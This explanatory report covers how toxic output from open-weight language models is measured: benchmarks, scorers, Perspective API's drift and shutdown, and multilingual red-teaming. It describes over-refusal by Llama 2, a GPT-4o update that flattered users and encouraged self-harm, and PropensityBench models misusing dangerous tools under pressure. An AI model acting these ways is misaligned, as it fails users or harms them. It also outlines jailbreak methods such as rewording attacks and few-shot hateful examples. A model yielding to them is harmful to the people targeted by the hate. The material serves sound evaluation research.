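# Measuring toxic output and using interactive human feedback in open-weight language models

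## What is measured, and what open weights change

An open-weight language model is a text generator with trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. The developer may or may not also publish the training data and code. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Such models learn from very large collections of web text that include insults and slurs, so companies, universities and hobbyists test them for toxic and otherwise harmful output. Many of these groups also collect people's reactions to a model's answers, to judge the model or train it further.

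### One model, three toxicity rates

Three papers report different toxicity rates for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. Meta's own paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports 21.25%, while *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, reports 77.3%. Both teams used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful but without slurs. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reports 9.2%, with most of its prompts taken from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-sentences from the web.

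All three figures can be right, because a toxicity rate depends on both the model and the test. A test has four parts: the prompts given to the model, the generation settings, the scorer that labels each answer as toxic or not, and the aggregation rule that turns thousands of labels into one number. The scorer may be a classifier, another language model or a person. A benchmark fixes all four parts so that other people can run the same test.

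| | Meta | Allen Institute and University of Washington | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | ToxiGen, though not the original prompt set | Original ToxiGen set, hateful prompts only, 500 per group | 2,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them chosen for severe toxicity; 400 on race, age, gender and religion |
| Generation | A little randomness (temperature 0.1) | Always the likeliest next word; stop at the first new line | Always the likeliest next word; stop after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
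| Scorer | ToxiGen's metric | Classifier from the ToxiGen project | Separate hate-speech classifier |
| Aggregate | Share of texts labelled toxic | Share of texts labelled toxic | Share of texts labelled toxic |
| Rate for Llama 2 7B | 21.25% | 77.3% | 9.2% |

The prompts probably account for much of the spread. Hawkins and his co-authors used the same model, settings and scorer for each prompt type, and their result was about seven times higher on the severely toxic prompts (15.2%) than on a random sample (2.2%).

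The two ToxiGen teams reported very different toxicity rates, but their rates moved in the same direction between the first Llama and Llama 2. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter version fell in both tests (from 23.00% to 21.25% at Meta, and from 85.4% to 77.3% in the other), and the rate for the 13-billion-parameter version rose in both. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest that a toxicity rate should be compared with other rates from the same test, not trusted by itself as a fact about the model.

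Different ways of counting toxic outputs can make compatible results look contradictory. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had the small version of GPT-2, an early open-weight model from OpenAI, continue each prompt 25 times. For 48% of the non-toxic prompts, at least one continuation was toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran the same model once per prompt and found 4.2% of continuations toxic. This lower figure does not imply a less toxic model, because if every continuation had an independent 4.2% chance of being toxic, 25 tries would yield at least one toxic continuation for about 66% of prompts. The observed 48% is lower than that, as one would expect if toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts. The two teams also used different subsets of the prompts and different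 versions of the scorer, so their results can only be compared roughly.

### Toxicity, hate speech and harm

Toxicity usually means rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language, but each test defines it differently. Perspective API, the Google classifier used for both GPT-2 figures, defines it as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. Meta's definition includes implicitly hateful content. The Oxford team's classifier detects abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, which is closer to hate speech. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the broader definitions, which also covers harmful content and incitement to violence.

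*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) separates toxicity from hate speech by the target. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic, while toxicity covers rudeness in general. "Your essay is garbage and so are you" is toxic but does not attack anyone's religion or origin. A calm remark that some ethnic group is poor because its members do not value education contains no rude words, but it is the kind of sentence ToxiGen was built to collect.

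Harmful output includes not only toxic language but also help with dangerous or illegal acts, which can be politely worded. Meta's paper includes a scam email written by an early version of Llama 2, in which the sender hopes the reader is in good health and then asks for $10,000. A scorer that looks for rudeness is unlikely to flag it.

These distinctions matter whenever a score for one thing is used to measure another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses Perspective's toxicity score to check whether models complied with requests for hate speech, on the stated assumption that hate speech scores high. That assumption is reasonable for crude hate speech but doubtful when the hate speech is polite, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against taking such a match for granted.

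### Base models and chat models

A base model is trained only to continue text. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Testers give a base model the start of a sentence and score the continuation. A direct request is a poor test because a base model might continue "Write a rude letter to my neighbour" with another writing exercise instead of a letter, which would not show whether it tends to produce toxic text.

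People use chat models by asking for things, so testers mostly send them requests, which the models may refuse. After safety training, for example, Llama 2's chat model declined to write a scam email.

Continuation tests still work on chat models, but only if the text is placed inside an instruction. The Allen Institute and Washington team gave base models the raw ToxiGen text, but gave tuned models the text in a chat template with a request to complete it. The wording of that instruction is then part of the test. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) runs 1,200 toxic prompts under three system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text), so each model gets three toxicity rates. One system prompt only requests a continuation, another demands toxic and violent content, and the third forbids toxicity even if the user asks for it.

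Chat training generally lowers the rate of toxic output. In all four pairs that the Oxford team compared, the chat version scored below its base model. Google's Gemma 2 2B fell from 6.6% to 0.6%, but Llama 2 7B fell only from 9.2% to 6.3%. A model can score low either by continuing the text without toxic content or by declining to continue it. One 13-billion-parameter model in *How Far Can Camels Go?* produced toxic text for 0.1% of prompts, against 10.6% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its developers suspected that the rate was so low because the model had overlearned refusal.

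### Propensity and capability

A capability is something a model is able to do; a propensity is something it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, list toxicity among the propensities and give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how steep the curve is. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

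P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

so that success is likely only while θ, now the strength of the tendency, lies in a band between b₁ and b₂. Too little of the tendency causes failure, and so does too much.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on four other tendencies, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so its fit to toxicity remains a conjecture. The conjecture is plausible because wrongful refusals increased as Meta added safety data to Llama 2's training, especially on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. They also object to the usual practice of reporting a propensity as one overall rate, because that rate shifts with the mix of situations in the test. For example, the Oxford figure for Llama 2 would have been 2.2% if the test had used only the random prompts. A single rate can also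 confuse a tendency with an ability or with a refusal mechanism.

Producing toxic language takes no rare knowledge, and even GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, can do it. Detailed help with a biological weapon requires knowledge that a model may lack. Research on training data supports this distinction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from recent experiments that removing whole fields of science from the training data can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, although one such attempt on gpt-oss did not work. Filtering out toxic text does not seem to give comparably durable protection.

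When a capable model produces no toxic text in a test, we should conclude only that it did not tend to under those conditions. It may behave differently under others. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, found rates as low as 2.2% under standard tests (for OpenAI's o3), but up to 59.3% among such low-scoring models when testers applied pressure. Misusing tools is different from insulting people, but in both cases a mild test may be a poor guide to behavior under pressure.

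### What open weights change

With a closed model, users send text to a company's servers and get text back. The company can filter the text in both directions, watch for misuse, ban customers and quickly replace the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases, GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if it took the file down.

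A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out, and further training can remove the model's own refusals. The developer also can't see which versions people run or what those versions write. A toxicity rate for an open-weight model therefore covers one file in one set-up, both of which users may have changed, whereas a rate for a company's service covers the model and its filters as the company has set them that day.

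Open weights mostly make measurement easier, because a downloaded model stays the same while a hosted one can change under the same name. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues ran GPT-2 on their own machines and reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. Six years later, the computing available to three students was enough to test GPT-2 again, whereas retesting GPT-3 depends on what OpenAI still offers. Open weights also make it easy to repeat a test, which is necessary because results can vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes five runs of one safety test on an unchanged model, with some randomness in the generation. The results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusion.

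Tests on a downloaded model can also stay private, which helps anyone who wants to keep test questions out of future training data. They stay private only if the scorer runs locally too. Surana and colleagues ran GPT-2 themselves but sent every continuation to Perspective, which limited them to one request per second. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to score with open-weight models that have clear version numbers.

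Finally, open weights let testers look inside a model. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) records the internal activity of small chat models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and finds the signal for toxicity mainly in the first and last layers. Whether this holds for much larger models is an open question. Surana and colleagues adjusted the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to each possible next word, raising them for words favoured by a copy trained on civil comments and lowering them for words favoured by a copy trained on toxic ones. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.2% to zero, but each text took about ten times as long to generate.

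### Interactive feedback

Judgments about a model can come from automatic scorers or from the people who talk to it. Interactive feedback is what those people reveal about the model's answers during a conversation, through a rating, a correction, a choice between two answers or just their next message.

Such reactions can be used to judge a model. For *How Far Can Camels Go?*, 18 annotators read pairs of answers to 332 fixed instructions without knowing which model wrote each answer. They marked whether each answer was acceptable, then which was more helpful and how clearly. Both questions are necessary because the better of two answers may still be bad. This was similar to live feedback but more controlled, since the instructions were the same for everyone.

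The other use is training. Meta's annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw an unsafe answer from Llama 2, compared several answers and picked the safest. Meta trained a reward model on those choices. This second model predicts which answer people would prefer, and Meta used its scores to adjust the chat model.

Open weights change who can collect and use feedback. A company that runs a chat service can gather feedback as people use it. A developer that publishes a model's weights receives none unless users choose to send it, but anyone who has the weights can collect feedback from their own users and train their own copy on it.

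## Prompts that draw out toxic text, and the rates computed from them

Many of the prompts in use today come from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built in 2020 to imitate autocomplete, where a person types the start of a sentence and a model finishes it. Later prompt sets contain requests for other things, such as a hateful statement about a minority or instructions for a crime, and the rates computed from them have a different meaning.

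### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and used Perspective API to score each one's toxicity from 0 to 1. Because toxic sentences are fairly rare online, the team drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range, 100,000 in all, instead of sampling at random. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt, which averaged about 12 tokens. Roughly 22,000 prompts score at least 0.5 on their own and count as toxic, while the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

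This way of sampling makes the human-written second halves more toxic, because a sentence with a high overall score but a clean first half probably has its toxicity in the second half. The second halves therefore score higher on average (0.38) than the prompts (0.29), and they are a poor baseline for what people normally write after a mild opening. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a large language model, attributes the high human figure for mild prompts to the sampling. The model's own continuations were more toxic when the prompts were more toxic.

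Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two modes of CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text it should imitate. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. On toxic prompts, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation 88% of the time and GPT-3 87%. On non-toxic prompts, the five rates ranged from 44% to 60%, with CTRL's Wikipedia mode the lowest. That mode had been clearly less toxic than the other models when writing without a prompt, but it lost most of that advantage when given half a sentence from the web.

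### What 25 tries do to a rate

Gehman and colleagues summarised the continuations with two measures. Suppose there are N prompts and k continuations of each, and let sᵢⱼ be the toxicity score of continuation j of prompt i. Then

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. To get the first measure, a tester keeps the worst score for each prompt and averages those scores. The second is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reached 0.5. An ordinary violation rate counts every continuation separately:

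violation rate = (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ [sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5].

Both 2020 measures rise with k, the number of continuations sampled per prompt, even though the model stays the same. If each continuation has an independent 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. With 10 continuations it is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. A toxicity probability reported without k is therefore close to meaningless, and any standard for these tests has to fix k.

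Real data from GPT-2 also show this effect. When the model generated text without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. About 33% of the sets of 25 contained a toxic text, which corresponds to a rate of 1.6% per text.

The reverse calculation can give the wrong answer when some prompts are more likely than others to draw out toxic text. For example, one model might have a 2% chance of toxicity on every prompt, while another always writes toxic text on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a violation rate of 2%, but over 25 continuations the first has a toxicity probability of 40% and the second has one of 2%. A filter on a few kinds of prompt could fix the second model but not the first. Publishing the violation rate next to the toxicity probability would let a developer see which model they have.

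An uneven k may have affected one of the comparisons in the 2020 paper. Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the text as the model writes it, took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for the other methods. PPLM came out best on non-toxic prompts, with a toxicity probability of 17%, against 23% for the runner-up, which was further training on non-toxic text. If the 17% rests on 10 draws, the ranking of these two methods is uncertain, because PPLM's figure for 25 draws could lie anywhere from 17% (if a few prompts account for all the toxic continuations) to 37% (if all prompts are equally likely to produce one).

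Which measure is right depends on the product. The violation rate describes what a user sees when a chatbot gives one answer. The toxicity probability better reflects what someone sees when asking for many suggestions, or the risk that one of many users with the same question gets a toxic answer. *GLaM* suggests that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem for an application. At that rate, 22% of prompts would yield a toxic continuation within 25 tries.

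### What other prompt sets ask of a model

RealToxicityPrompts tests how a model completes sentences that other people began. It mostly catches swearing, insults and sexual language, because the scorer used to sort the sentences responds strongly to such words. ToxiGen tests for hatred expressed without them. It contains more than 270,000 statements about 13 minority groups, and some of the statements are benign. Liu and colleagues report that, to produce the hard cases, a toxicity classifier scored possible wordings as a language model wrote each statement, and the procedure used those scores to find text that the classifier would misjudge. Several existing classifiers had trouble separating the toxic statements from the benign ones.

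In a ToxiGen test, the model reads statements of this kind and the tester checks whether it continues in the same way. The benign statements are also useful, because a model might write something hateful whenever a prompt merely mentions a minority. A tester who uses only the hateful statements, as the Allen Institute and Washington team did with Llama 2, will get a higher rate and can't detect this problem.

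The prompts in Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are direct requests for something harmful, rather than text to continue. Do-Not-Answer consists of 939 instructions that a responsible model should decline. HarmBench pairs a list of harmful tasks with automated attacks, which reword a request or add text to it until the model complies, and reports the share of attacks that succeed. SORRY-Bench spreads its requests evenly over several dozen topics, so that a model can't do well by refusing only the most obvious ones. It also rephrases them, for example in slang or another language, to check whether the model still refuses.

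These three tests count compliance, not rude language, so they need a scorer that recognises compliance. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) instead averaged Perspective's toxicity score over models' answers to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals). Most models scored low, and open-weight models scored about the same as proprietary ones. These scores suggest that most models used little rude language, but they are weak evidence on whether open-weight models are as hard to jailbreak as proprietary ones, because polite compliance can score as low as a refusal.

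Invented requests also tend to resemble one another. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper on LifeTox, a collection of harmful life advice, found that prompts written to attack a model lead to predictable and repetitive scenarios. ToxicChat avoids this problem by using real queries that people sent to open-source chatbots. The ToxicChat paper reports that more and more jailbreak attempts appeared during labelling.

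### Why a violation rate needs an over-refusal rate

A model that refuses every prompt has a violation rate of zero on all of these tests, but it is useless. XSTest checks for excessive refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model declines. XSTest also includes 200 similar prompts that are harmful, to catch models that answer everything.

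The violation rate alone is not enough to choose between two models. In an invented example, model A complies with 5% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of harmless look-alikes, while model B complies with 1% and refuses 40%. B's violation rate is one-fifth of A's. If a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 1,000 are harmless look-alikes, A gives 5 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 30 harmless requests, while B gives 1 harmful answer and wrongly refuses 400. Whether 4 fewer harmful answers are worth 370 more wrongful refusals depends on what the answers contain. Most services would probably choose A if the harmful answers were insults, but they might well choose B if the answers gave help with a biological weapon.

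Developers face this trade-off in practice. Meta saw wrongful refusals increase as it added safety data to Llama 2. The over-refusal benchmark XSTest uses prompts chosen because they were likely to confuse a model, so a 40% refusal rate on it does not mean that the model refuses 40% of ordinary questions.

The same problem affects attempts to make base models less toxic, even though these models are not trained to refuse. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba. In one method, Self-Examination, the model checks its own text, tries again up to three times if the text looks harmful, and returns nothing if the retries also look harmful. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.243. The paper's own method, which edits the weights to remove directions linked to toxic words, lowered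 it to 0.253.

They also measured how well each version predicted Wikipedia text, how repetitive its writing was and how closely it matched Wikipedia articles. Self-Examination left all three almost unchanged. But encyclopedia text would rarely set off the self-check, so these measures probably wouldn't show whether a version withholds harmless answers about topics such as racism or sexual health. Harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones would be a better test of that.

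### Languages other than English

All the prompt sets above are entirely or mostly in English. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) extends the half-sentence design to 17 languages, with 425,000 prompts from web text, an average of 25,000 per language. The languages are the ones that Perspective could score, so they include Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian but not Tamil, Malay, Bengali or Swahili.

Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, built a test for languages that this approach leaves out. They started from hateful statements written for Singapore, in Singlish (a local variety mixed with English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and added English for comparison. The test has three tasks:

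- **Conversation.** One speaker makes a hateful statement and the model writes the reply.
- **Fill in the blank.** The model completes a hateful statement with one of 15 social groups, or answers "I am not sure".
- **Tweet.** The model turns a hateful statement into an engaging tweet with the same meaning.

They ran the first and third tasks with no examples, then again with two examples of hateful output placed in the prompt. Five of the six models were open-weight, including SeaLLM and SEA-LION, which their developers had adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The sixth was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The team ran everything three times at low randomness and averaged the results. These are the shares of hateful outputs in English and in Tamil:

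| Model | Conversation, no examples (English / Tamil) | Conversation, two examples (English / Tamil) | Tweet, no examples (English / Tamil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 0.3% / 0.1% | 8.8% / 58.4% | 10.2% / 33.8% |
| SeaLLM | 2.9% / 14.6% | 2.3% / 19.3% | 9.4% / 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% / 7.9% | 0.7% / 11.1% | 11.9% / 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 22.7% | 0.1% / 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% / 4.0% | 3.7% / 14.4% | 33.2% / 57.0% |
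| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 1.5% / 45.0% |

English results did not reliably predict Tamil results. Qwen wrote almost no hateful tweets in English but wrote them for more than a third of the Tamil statements. Rates also depended on the task. SEA-LION looked like one of the safest models in the study in plain Tamil conversation, but its rate rose from 0.1% to 58.4% when it was given two hateful examples. Adapting models to the region did not reliably lower the rates either, since SeaLLM had the highest Tamil rate in plain conversation.

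The results only partly support Hu and colleagues' suggestion that models have weaker safeguards in languages with less training data. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1's highest rate on the tweet task was in Chinese (75.3%), which has plenty of training data. Adding examples did not always raise the rate. On the same task, SEA-LION's rate in Malay fell from 28.2% to 4.3% when the prompt contained two hateful tweets. The sets of statements also differ in size, from 2,563 in English to 1,581 in Malay, so some of the gap between languages could come from the statements themselves. GPT-4o mini labelled the outputs and was also one of the models tested, so its own low rates in conversation deserve some caution, although a manual check of a sample agreed well with its labels.

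Invalid answers can distort a comparison of bias rates, as the fill-in-the-blank task shows. Mistral chose a social group in 18% of the English items and 99% of the Singlish ones, but its output for the other 82% of the English items was invalid, and Hu and colleagues counted invalid outputs as neutral. In both languages, every valid answer named a group, and none was "I am not sure". The rates differ because Mistral gave valid answers more often in Singlish, so readers need the share of invalid answers as well as the share of biased ones.

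### One benchmark name, several tests

Few recent papers run RealToxicityPrompts as Gehman and colleagues did. Sampling 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts produces 2.5 million texts per model, so many researchers use a subset, such as the Oxford team's 2,000 prompts. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes a testing library from Amazon, mentions a subset marked "Challenging" that is likely to draw out toxic text.

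Duan and colleagues use 1,199 challenging prompts. These probably come from the 2020 paper, in which 1,225 prompts led all five untreated models to produce text that scored at least 0.9. Some of those prompts were toxic themselves, while others looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of". Because the prompts were selected for drawing toxic text from models from 2020 and earlier, a score on them describes a near-worst case and doesn't represent the whole collection. They may also miss the kinds of prompts that draw toxic text from newer models.

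Duan and colleagues also changed the rest of the test. They scored only the first 10 tokens of each continuation, used an open-source classifier called Detoxify, and reported the average score. The 0.452 for Qwen3-8B is therefore an average score, not the share of its continuations that were toxic. For a second test, they used about 1,500 prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, all in English, although the benchmark covers 17 languages. Their comparison of methods is still informative because they tested every method with the same prompts and classifier.

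Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven open models on the toxicity prompts of DecodingTrust, a collection of safety tests that took those prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They report an expected maximum toxicity and a toxicity probability, but they describe the first as the highest score a model could reach and the second as its average score. These descriptions can't both be right, because the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would then have an average of 0.99 and a maximum of 0.84 on toxic prompts. The numbers make sense under the 2020 definitions, so the mistake is probably in the descriptions, not the results.

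Like the Oxford team, they found lower toxicity after chat training. On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.8% in the base version to 62.8% in the chat version, and on non-toxic prompts it fell from 20.3% to 2.6%. Comparing the 20.3% with GPT-2's 48% doesn't show whether base models have improved since 2020, because their description of the method doesn't give the number of continuations per prompt, and using fewer continuations would by itself lower the figure.

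Developers' own reports on open models are no easier to compare. *Apertus* (2025) presents a family of Swiss models whose developers released the training data and code along with the weights. The developers also published the charter of 11 principles that guided training on controversial topics, and surveyed Swiss residents about it. In about 91% of responses on the principle of preventing harm, residents said chatbots should always follow it. To apply the charter in training, the developers used another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, to rate answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. Those ratings cover accuracy and courtesy as well as harm, so they can't serve as a toxicity rate.

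In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) describe a model for Hindi and English and test it with ToxiGen. They conclude that its toxicity is lower than or comparable to that of Sarvam-1, another Indian model, and similar multilingual models. They credit their training data for safe answers in both languages, but their toxicity chart covers only English. Given the Singapore results, safe answers in English are weak evidence that the model also answers safely in Hindi.

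| Work | Prompts | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | About 100,000 from RealToxicityPrompts | Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability over 25 continuations |
| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | Jailbreak prompts | Average Perspective score of the answers |
| Pundalik and colleagues | A selection of ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity according to ToxiGen's classifier, as a chart for English |
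| Duan and colleagues | 1,199 from RealToxicityPrompts; about 1,500 English ones from PolygloToxicityPrompts | Average Detoxify score of the first 10 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Toxic and non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust | Measures with the 2020 names but different descriptions |

No two rows give directly comparable figures. With open weights, this is fairly easy to fix. Anyone who has the models can run them all on the same prompts, with the same k and scorer, without waiting for the developers to agree on a method.

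## How outputs are scored, and how far scorers agree

People can't read every output of a large toxicity test, so testers use automatic scorers for most of the labelling. These scorers make mistakes, and different scorers measure different things. When toxic output is rare, outputs wrongly labelled toxic can account for most of the reported rate.

### How a text gets its label

Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled. The classifier gives each new text a score, usually from 0 to 1, and the tester chooses a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Perspective API and the open-source Detoxify both work this way.

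A guard model is a language model further trained to apply a safety policy. It reads a request, an answer or both, and writes a verdict such as "unsafe", often with a category. The categories differ between products. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers 14 kinds of hazard, while Google's ShieldGemma covers four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists three separate tasks for WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI: detecting malicious requests, harmful answers and refusals.

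A judge model is a general language model that follows a tester's written instructions. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave such models a one-sentence definition of rudeness from the social network Bluesky and asked whether each post met it, yes or no. A tester can change what a judge looks for by editing the definition, but this makes the wording part of the scorer.

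Most scorers have little information about who is speaking, to whom and why. Hartmann and colleagues list the errors that earlier studies found in Perspective. It tended to flag reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and it misclassified replies that argue against hate as hateful. It flagged African-American English too often, a fault some academic classifiers share. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also missed implicit hate, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. Measured toxicity rates can therefore be too high for a model that writes in a dialect and too low for one that writes polite bigotry.

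The threshold is also a problem, because no single setting suits every test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guard models by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a strict setting and a loose one. On prompts from ToxicChat, its 8-billion-parameter version scores 68.9 with the strict setting and 82.8 with the loose one. On Aegis, another labelled collection, the strict setting scores higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 for the loose one. The people who labelled the two collections probably had different standards for what counts as harmful.

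### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. It was free and fast, and by 2021 it had handled as many as 500 million requests a day. Researchers adopted it for the same reasons, and once RealToxicityPrompts and other benchmarks used it, new papers had to use it too for their results to be comparable.

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but the people who labelled the training data could call a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model therefore learned a broader concept than the public definition describes. They also doubt that toxicity generally drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media.

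The scores are hard to interpret. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would find a text toxic, or that the text is twice as bad as one that scores 0.4. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which is far from the mix in most tests. Suppose that, in this balanced collection, a score of 0.8 did correspond to an 80% chance of toxicity, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, and the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the collection, the odds for a text with the same score are

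4 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.08,

which is a probability of about 7.5%. A threshold that works on balanced data can therefore flag mostly harmless texts when toxicity is rare.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. This hardly affects the 20-token continuations that Gehman and colleagues used, but a chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs, and Perspective would not score anything toxic in the later ones.

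The Perspective API's accuracy varied by language and subject. It gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and it rated German texts as more toxic than comparable texts in other languages. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human labels for incivility was at most 0.33 (out of 1) at any threshold. Outsiders could not explain these gaps because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or exactly how they had labelled the data.

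### What retraining did to published results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But users could not request an older version, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. Its published scores date from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which the paper reports as a 49% fall, although the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

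Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose sharply for several prompts with swear words inside longer words. The new version may well have been more accurate, but researchers were comparing its scores with those from the old version.

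Rescoring the same outputs at a later date can change how models rank. HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford University, had collected five continuations from each of 37 models for the same 1,000 prompts, and had scored each model around the time it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored continuations in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. Many models had similar rates, so OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd (first is least toxic) even though its rate fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

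Retraining the scorer did not lower every model's toxicity rate in the same proportion, so comparing texts scored by different versions can give a misleading ranking. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, and its developers had copied the figures for rival methods from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA's figure fell to 23.6%, but the method compared less well with its rivals than it had on publication.

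Rescoring only the continuations causes another error. The "toxic prompts" group still contains thousands of prompts that the new version scores as mild, and mild prompts draw milder continuations. When the team rescored the prompts as well, the models' toxicity on toxic prompts went up. They recommend publishing generated texts with the date of scoring, and rescoring old texts before any comparison. Their study was possible only because earlier teams had released their texts.

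### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after 31 December 2026, the last day of service given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool.

Hartmann and colleagues looked at how much research this affects. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

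| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| To score or test language models | 61 |
| To study online discussion | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the object of a critique | 18 |

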